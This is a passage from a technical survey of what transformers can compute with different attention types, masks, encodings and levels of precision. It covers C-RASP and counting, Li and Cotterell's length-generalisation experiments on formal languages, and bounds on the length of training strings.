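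Jerad and colleagues prove that conventional rotary encodings can simulate Y if the gap between the best score and all others is large enough. For any given length, a suitable angle and precision exist, which gives a transformer for strings up to that length but not a characterisation for all lengths.

### Exact sums inside attention

Soft attention cannot compare large counts at fixed precision, because its weights round to zero. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove that transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention recognise exactly the languages of C-RASP. Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP, a small programming language, in *Counting Like Transformers*. An earlier counting logic by Chiang and colleagues made little use of order. Its formulas need only two layers and the output of attention at a single position.

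A C-RASP program computes truth values and counts at every position of a string. The count #[φ] is the number of positions so far, including the current one, where φ is true. A program can add and subtract counts, compare them, and use the results in further counts. For DYCK-1, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, two lines are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bad} &= \#[b] > \#[a]\\
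\text{accept} &= \big(\#[a] = \#[b]\big) \wedge \big(\#[\text{bad}] = 0\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The program gives its answer at the last symbol. On abba, it rejects, although the string contains as many a's as b's:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a |
| #[a] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| #[b] | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | no | no | yes | no |
| #[bad] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | no |

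For CNT, the set of strings $a^nb^n$, "bad" becomes "the symbol here is an a and #[b] is at least 1", which detects an a after a b.

Attention can compare two counts even if it rounds the result afterwards. Let ε be the smallest positive number at the given precision. Suppose a position attends equally to all a's and b's so far, with each b contributing ε and each a contributing 0. The exact average is ε times the proportion of b's, so it is greater than ε/2 exactly when b's are in the majority. Rounding to the nearest number gives ε in that case and 0 otherwise, provided that ties round to 0. The rounded value therefore shows whether b's outnumber a's, even if the counts are in the millions and differ by 1.

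Conversely, attention in this model can do no more than compare counts. Only finitely many vectors can occur in each layer. Let $c_v$ be the number of available positions with the vector $v$, $e_v$ the exponential of its score, and $x_v$ the number it contributes. The average is at least $t$ exactly when

$$\sum_v c_v\, e_v\, (x_v - t) \ge 0.$$

This is a linear inequality in the counts, so a C-RASP program can test it. A real-time counter machine can also track such a sum, using a counter for its size and the state for its sign. C-RASP therefore stays within the counter languages, the largest class in the chain.

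However, C-RASP does not recognise all the regular languages. On strings that consist only of b's, every truth value in a C-RASP program eventually stops changing as the position increases. This holds for the symbol tests because every symbol is b. If φ eventually stops changing, then #[φ] eventually either stays constant or grows by 1 per position. Any sum or difference of such counts therefore eventually stays constant or changes by a fixed amount per position, so a comparison between them also stops changing. But whether $b^n$ belongs to PARITY changes with every $n$, so no C-RASP program recognises PARITY. The same argument excludes $(aa)^*$.

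*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that transformers with average hard attention can express more than linear inequalities. Without masks, positional encodings or a limit on precision, they recognise exactly the languages definable by combinations of polynomial inequalities between symbol counts. One example is the language of strings in which the number of b's is the square of the number of a's, such as aabbbb.

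The transformer can multiply counts by averaging repeatedly. Suppose every position holds the same number $x$ between 0 and 1. A feedforward step keeps $x$ at the a's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. If the string contains $k$ a's among $n$ positions, the average over the whole string is then $xk/n$. Starting with $x = 1$, doing both steps twice gives $k^2/n^2$. If the string has an end marker that occurs only once, keeping $x$ at the marker alone gives $x/n$. The transformer can use this to put the number of b's over the same denominator, $n^2$, and compare it with $k^2$.

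Nothing in this model depends on the order of symbols, so it cannot recognise even FIRST. It cannot recognise PARITY either, because the sign of a polynomial in one variable eventually stops changing.

These counting abilities make transformers harder to analyse. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in non-negative integers. It follows that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer of this kind accepts any string at all. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* notes that, for masked unique hard attention without positional encodings, it is decidable whether a transformer accepts any string and whether two transformers recognise the same language. Such transformers can be converted into finite automata, for which algorithms can answer both questions.

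Which type of attention is more expressive also depends on precision. At fixed precision, unique hard attention with the rightmost rule recognises strictly more languages than average hard attention. According to *Unique Hard Attention*, average hard attention is the more expressive of the two when precision is unbounded.

### The models compared

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the models use strict future masking and no positional encoding. The soft-attention models without exact sums use fixed precision.

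| Model | Class | Contains | Does not contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention, or unique hard attention with the leftmost rule | Left-deterministic polynomials | FIRST | LAST |
| Unique hard attention to the farthest match in both directions | Unambiguous polynomials | LAST | LT-2 |
| Unique hard attention, rightmost rule | Star-free languages | LT-2 | $(aa)^*$ |
| Unique hard attention, with masks that include the current position | Stutter-invariant star-free languages | LT-2 | TWO |
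| Unique hard attention with periodic sine and cosine encodings | Regular languages in AC⁰ | $(aa)^*$ | PARITY |
| Soft attention, all heads local with window 1 | Definite languages, LTL[Y] | LAST | FIRST |
| Soft attention, global heads and local heads with window 1 | LTL[P, Y] | $(ab)^*$ | $\{a,b,d\}^*a\{c,d\}^*$ |
| Soft attention with periodic rotary encodings | LTL[P, MOD] | $(aa)^*$ | LAST |
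| Soft attention with exact sums | C-RASP | CNT | PARITY |
| Average hard attention without masks or a limit on precision | Polynomial inequalities between symbol counts | Strings with $k$ a's and $k^2$ b's | FIRST |

The chain of five classes orders languages by the descriptions they require. A transformer model that matches one of these classes recognises every language in the smaller ones. For other models, a language's place in the chain does not show how hard it is to recognise. With periodic rotary encodings, a transformer can recognise $(aa)^*$ but not LAST, even though LAST belongs to a smaller class. With exact sums inside attention, it can recognise CNT, which no finite automaton recognises, but not PARITY, which a two-state automaton recognises. PARITY is outside all ten classes in the table.

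## What trained transformers learn from each class

Even when suitable parameters exist, training may fail to find them, or may find parameters that work only at the lengths in the training data. Li and Cotterell tested their theorem by training transformers on twelve languages from the five classes and measuring length generalisation.

### Twelve languages

The transformers met the theorem's assumptions, with soft attention, strict future masking, no positional encoding and 32-bit numbers. They had 5 layers and vectors of 64 entries. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500, with 512 strings at each length. For comparison, Li and Cotterell trained an LSTM with 256 memory units. They trained each kind of network 15 times per language, once for each combination of five random seeds and three learning rates, with a million steps per run. A transformer passed if at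 least one run classified every test string correctly. This criterion suits a claim about expressivity, which requires only one working set of parameters.

| Smallest class | Language | Transformer, best run (%) | Transformer, mean (%) | LSTM, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | CNT | 83.3 | 53.6 | 86.9 |
| Regular | PARITY | 52.1 | 50.6 | 100.0 |
| Star-free | DYCK-(1,2) | 83.4 | 64.2 | 99.3 |
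| Star-free | DYCK-(1,1) | 87.7 | 71.5 | 88.8 |
| Star-free | LT-2 | 62.1 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| Unambiguous | RDP-1 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| Unambiguous | LAST | 64.8 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| Left-deterministic | PT-2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Left-deterministic | LT-1 (contains an a) | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| Left-deterministic | LDP-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Left-deterministic | LDP-1 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
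| Left-deterministic | FIRST | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The LSTM's best run reached 100% on every language, while the transformer's best run did so only on the five left-deterministic polynomials, as the theorem predicts.

These figures come from the May 2025 version of the paper. In its abstract, Li and Cotterell write that transformers "generalize perfectly" on the languages within their capacity; in the December version's abstract, they write "generalize reliably" instead. The best runs did generalize perfectly, but runs on LT-1, one of the simplest languages in the table, averaged only 88.8% accuracy.

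Outside the smallest class, the scores do not follow the order of the classes. RDP-1 and LAST are both unambiguous polynomials, but their best runs differ by 25 percentage points. The transformers did better on both Dyck languages than on LAST, although the Dyck languages belong to a larger class.

Chiang and Cholak had earlier constructed a transformer without masks that recognises FIRST, but had difficulty training one. Li and Cotterell suggest that a mask may be a more robust source of positional information than a positional encoding.

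### Failures within the attention span

The theorem relies on attention weights rounding to zero over long strings, but at 32-bit precision, strings of 500 symbols are far too short for this to happen. Li and Cotterell regard this as a favourable condition under which the transformers still showed no extra power. But it also means the limit in the theorem cannot have caused the failures.

Parameters that would pass all three tests for CNT and the two Dyck languages exist, but none of the 45 training runs produced them. Li and Cotterell made the negative examples for CNT by leaving out one a or one b, and those for the Dyck languages by flipping one symbol of a balanced string. Every positive example therefore has equally many a's and b's, and no negative example does. A single attention head at the end marker can tell them apart by averaging +1 for every a and −1 for every b. Apart from tiny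 rounding errors, the average is 0 for the positive examples and at least 0.002 away from 0 for the negative ones.

Even the last symbol is within reach at these lengths:

1. Under strict masking, only the first position has nothing to attend to, so the first layer can mark it.
2. In the second layer, position $i$ averages the marks at all earlier positions, which gives $1/(i-1)$.
3. In the third layer, the end marker ignores the first position, unless it is the only one, and gives every other position the score $-10^6/(i-1)$. In strings of up to 500 symbols, the last position beats its neighbour by at least 4, and so receives more than 98% of the weight.

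The factor of $10^6$ must grow with the square of the string's length, so no fixed finite set of numbers is enough for all lengths, which agrees with the theorem. For strings of 40 symbols, a factor of about 6,000 is enough. At 500 symbols, the same factor would give the last two positions almost equal weight, so a network that learned this method from short strings would fail on long ones. We don't know whether any of the trained networks used such a method, but it shows how a solution can depend on length even when no weight rounds to zero.

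Another weakness of the CNT result is that the networks may have seen only 60 different strings. There are 20 strings $a^nb^n$ with at most 40 symbols, and leaving out one $a$ or one $b$ from each gives 40 negative examples. If all the examples had this form, a network could have memorised them over the million training steps. It could also have told them apart by length, since the positive examples all have even length and the negative ones odd length. A two-state automaton can check whether a length is even, so the LSTM's perfect score doesn't show that it learned to count.

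The experiment thus supports using the theorem to predict what transformers learn in training, but it is only indirect evidence about what their parameters can express. Plausibly, transformers learn a rule that works at every length when a simple one exists, and otherwise learn one that depends on the training lengths. The LSTM result shows that the data were sufficient for one kind of network, but the same data may have been insufficient for another.

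### Predicting the next symbol

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers as language models on LDP-1, LDP-2 and RDP-1. A prediction counted as correct if the minimal DFA allowed the predicted symbol next. The best runs reached 100% on the two left-deterministic languages and 98.3% on RDP-1, where the mean was 73.6%. At 98.3% accuracy per symbol, a string of 40 symbols would contain at least one error about half the time if errors were independent.

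Li and Cotterell tested whether the networks tracked the DFA's state by training a small linear classifier to predict it from the outputs of all layers at each position. The classifier could separate the states for LDP-1 and LDP-2. For RDP-1, where the state depends on whether an a or a $b_1$ came last, the states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier made mistakes.

Other researchers have observed similar errors. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) mentions the "persistent glitches" of transformers on FlipFlop, the task of recalling the most recently stored value, and attributes them to the fact that no C-RASP program exists for FlipFlop.

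### Local attention and positional encodings

In May 2026 Li and Cotterell ran a similar experiment on eight languages with three types of transformer: one with only local heads, one with only global heads, and a hybrid with half of each. Besides accuracy, they measured the longest perfect length, which is the greatest length up to which a network makes no mistakes. The table gives the best run for each type, with a window of one position for the local heads. The maximum is 500, and 0 means that the network already made mistakes at length 41.

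| Language | Smallest logic that defines it | Local | Hybrid | Global | Global, with rotary encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma^*a$ | LTL[Y] | 500 | 500 | 74 | 51 |
| $\Sigma^*ab$ | LTL[Y] | 500 | 500 | 64 | 46 |
| $a\Sigma^*$ | LTL[P] | 0 | 500 | 500 | 260 |
| $\Sigma^*a\Sigma^*b\Sigma^*$ | LTL[P] | 0 | 500 | 500 | 406 |
| $(ab)^*$ | LTL[P, Y] | 0 | 500 | 132 | 110 |
| $\Sigma^*ab\Sigma^*$ | LTL[P, Y] | 0 | 500 | 85 | 50 |
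| $\{a,b,d\}^*a\{c,d\}^*$ | LTL[S] | 0 | 114 | 100 | 51 |
| $(a(ab)^*b)^*$ | LTL[S] | 0 | 126 | 320 | 106 |

Without positional encodings, every type reached 500 on exactly the languages the theory allows it. Wider windows did worse on last-symbol languages, as predicted. With a window of two positions, the best purely local run on $\Sigma^*a$ reached only 42.

The results in the last row are less clear-cut. Li and Cotterell write that hybrid attention generalises best on the two languages beyond LTL[P, Y]. But on the depth-2 brackets, the global transformer kept perfect accuracy for longer, both in its best run and on average. Its best accuracy on this language was 99.8%, while almost the same set-up reached 83.4% in 2025.

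A different choice of negative examples could explain the jump. With rotary encodings, purely local transformers with a window of four positions were perfect on this language up to length 500 in all 15 runs. Yet five layers with this window give the end marker information about only the last 20 symbols. If the negative examples had differed from a balanced string in one symbol at a random position, as in 2025, most of the errors would have come before those 20 symbols. The errors must therefore have been recognisable near the end of the string. The results without positional encodings support this, since the best accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.7% and 99.6% as the end marker received information about the last 5, 10 and 20 symbols. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that a local transformer can recognise nested brackets. On $(ab)^*$, the same networks never exceeded 59%.

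Li and Cotterell also trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture on WikiText-2, a collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next word or word fragment. Replacing half of the global heads by local heads with a window of one lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7, depending on the positional encoding. They describe this experiment as a sanity check, since the model and the dataset are small.

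In the table, conventional rotary encodings make the global transformer worse on all eight languages. In August 2026, Jerad and colleagues examined why, using the same training and test lengths. They varied the base, a constant that sets the rotation speeds and is usually 10,000. On $\Sigma^*a$, six of the seven bases they tried gave a longer perfect length on average than no encoding, up to 99.8 compared with 50.8. Only the usual base did worse, at 45.5. On $a\Sigma^*$, every base lowered the average, from 470.5 without an encoding to between 146.9 and 402.9. Jerad and colleagues conclude that conventional rotary encodings help a transformer find nearby symbols but can interfere with access to distant ones.

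They also trained transformers with periodic encodings designed for $(aa)^*$ and $(ab)^*$:

| Encoding | $(aa)^*$, longest perfect length | $(ab)^*$, longest perfect length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 96 |
| Periodic rotary | 500 | 500 |
| Periodic sine and cosine | 41 | 44 |

The language $(aa)^*$ contains only strings of even length, so a network that rejects every input is correct on all strings of length 41. Accuracy at that length therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the language.

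Jerad and colleagues prove that the two periodic encodings give a transformer the same expressivity, so suitable parameters for both languages also exist with sine and cosine encodings, but training did not find them. Failed training runs, including those in the 2025 experiment, are therefore weak evidence that a transformer cannot express a language.

### Conflicting results on counting

The poor result on CNT conflicts with earlier work. In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on more than 25 languages, and the transformers generalised well on several counter languages, including Shuffle-Dyck languages and Boolean expressions in prefix notation. They also learned $a^nb^nc^n$, which seems at least as hard as CNT, but did much worse than LSTMs on regular languages.

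In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Huang and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect transformers to succeed on counting tasks. They proved that an idealised form of training leads to length generalisation on every language with a C-RASP program, even without positional encodings. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this guarantee is asymptotic, since it concerns a sequence of transformers that are trained on longer and longer strings and converge to the same underlying algorithm. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training also succeeded or failed largely in line with whether a task had a C-RASP program.

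C-RASP has programs for CNT and for every DYCK-(1,$D$). The program for DYCK-(1,$D$) checks that the number of a's minus the number of b's is between 0 and $D$ at every position and equals 0 at the end. The two theories therefore make opposite predictions for CNT, DYCK-(1,1) and DYCK-(1,2), three of the seven languages on which Li and Cotterell's transformers failed. Both theories predict failure on PARITY.

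Much of the disagreement may come down to how far each experiment went. Yang and colleagues summarise Huang and colleagues' results as generalisation from length $N$ to $3N$. Li and Cotterell tested up to 12.5 times the training length, and themselves suggest that longer test strings may explain the difference from the 2020 results. In their own 2026 data, the best global transformer was perfect on $(ab)^*$ up to length 132 and on the depth-2 brackets up to 320. A test that stopped at 120, three times the training length, would have counted both as successes. (For the brackets, the apparently easier negative examples may have helped.)

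The training task also differs. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained their networks to predict the possible next symbols at every position, so each string provided many training signals. Li and Cotterell gave their networks one yes-or-no label per string, and the CNT training data probably contained only 60 different strings. A useful next experiment would train the same networks on CNT with more varied negative examples and report, for both tasks, the longest string length at which accuracy is perfect.

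*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation so far, but C-RASP wrongly predicts success on PARITY$_k$. Li and Cotterell's theorem makes the same error if read as a prediction about training.

### How long training strings must be

A transformer that scores perfectly on strings up to length 500 may still fail on longer ones. A guarantee for all lengths requires a bound on how long the training strings must be. Yang and colleagues study this question in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. For programs or transformers up to a given size, the length complexity is the smallest N such that any two defining different languages differ on some string of length at most N. A learner given the correct answer for every string up to length N can, in principle, identify the language.

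For C-RASP, Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on this length, even for programs of depth two. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether a program accepts at least one string, by checking every string up to the bound for a difference between that program and one that accepts nothing. This problem is undecidable because C-RASP programs can encode the equations of Hilbert's tenth problem.

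The hard part is to encode multiplication, which C-RASP lacks. Yang and colleagues use strings of the form

$$x^n\,(z^n\,y\,\bar z^n\,\bar y)^m,$$

which contain $n$ x's, $m$ y's and $nm$ z's. With $n = 2$ and $m = 3$, for example, there are six z's. A program can check the order of the symbols by comparing counts. It can also check that all the blocks have the right length. At every $y$, the number of $z$'s minus the number of $\bar z$'s must equal the number of $x$'s, and at every $\bar y$ that difference must be zero.

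The result also holds for transformers that round everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers recognise exactly the languages of C-RASP. In the worst case, the length of the training strings needed grows faster with the size of the transformer than any computable function, though particular languages may need only short strings.

At fixed precision, there is a computable bound that is exponential in the size of the transformer. Such a transformer translates into an LTL[P] formula that is at most exponentially larger, and any satisfiable LTL[P] formula is true of some string whose length is polynomial in the size of the formula. Exponential length is also necessary in the worst case. For example, a one-layer transformer with $p$ bits of precision can recognise the strings with at least $2^p$ a's. It rejects every string shorter than $2^p$, so no such string distinguishes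 it from a transformer that rejects everything.

These bounds assume that the learner has the answers for all strings up to the given length. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues derived bounds that also take into account the number of training strings. They compare a trained transformer with one that computes the target, and construct a partially ordered DFA that detects whether the two have disagreed at any position. Suppose this DFA can change state at most $C$ times. If the transformers disagree at some position in a string, they also disagree somewhere in the string left after deleting every symbol that doesn't change the state, which has at most $C$ symbols. Two transformers that agree on all strings up to length $C$ therefore agree on all strings.

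Random strings of length $C$ are a poor way to find such a disagreement. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, the chance that the next symbol changes the state may be as low as $1/s$ at each step, so as few as one string in $s^C$ may go through all $C$ changes. At length $sC$, at least half of the strings do. If $s = 3$ and $C = 10$, increasing the length from 10 to 30 raises the guaranteed fraction from 1 in 59,049 to 1 in 2, and the number of strings that the bound requires falls by the same factor.

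Henry and colleagues tested these predictions on three families of tasks. The network had to detect whether a string contained at least $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, detect whether every symbol of the alphabet had occurred, or list the symbols that had followed the current one earlier in the string. Harder versions required more and longer training strings, but the size of the network mattered little. For the same total number of training symbols, training on fewer but longer strings often gave better accuracy on strings five times the training length.

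The proofs assume an idealised learner, such as one that draws parameters at random until they fit the training data. The constants are also very large. Henry and colleagues prove that any general bound on the number of state changes must grow at least linearly with the number of values the transformer can represent, which is about four billion for 32-bit numbers. Such a worst-case guarantee therefore cannot explain why 40 symbols were enough for the five left-deterministic languages.
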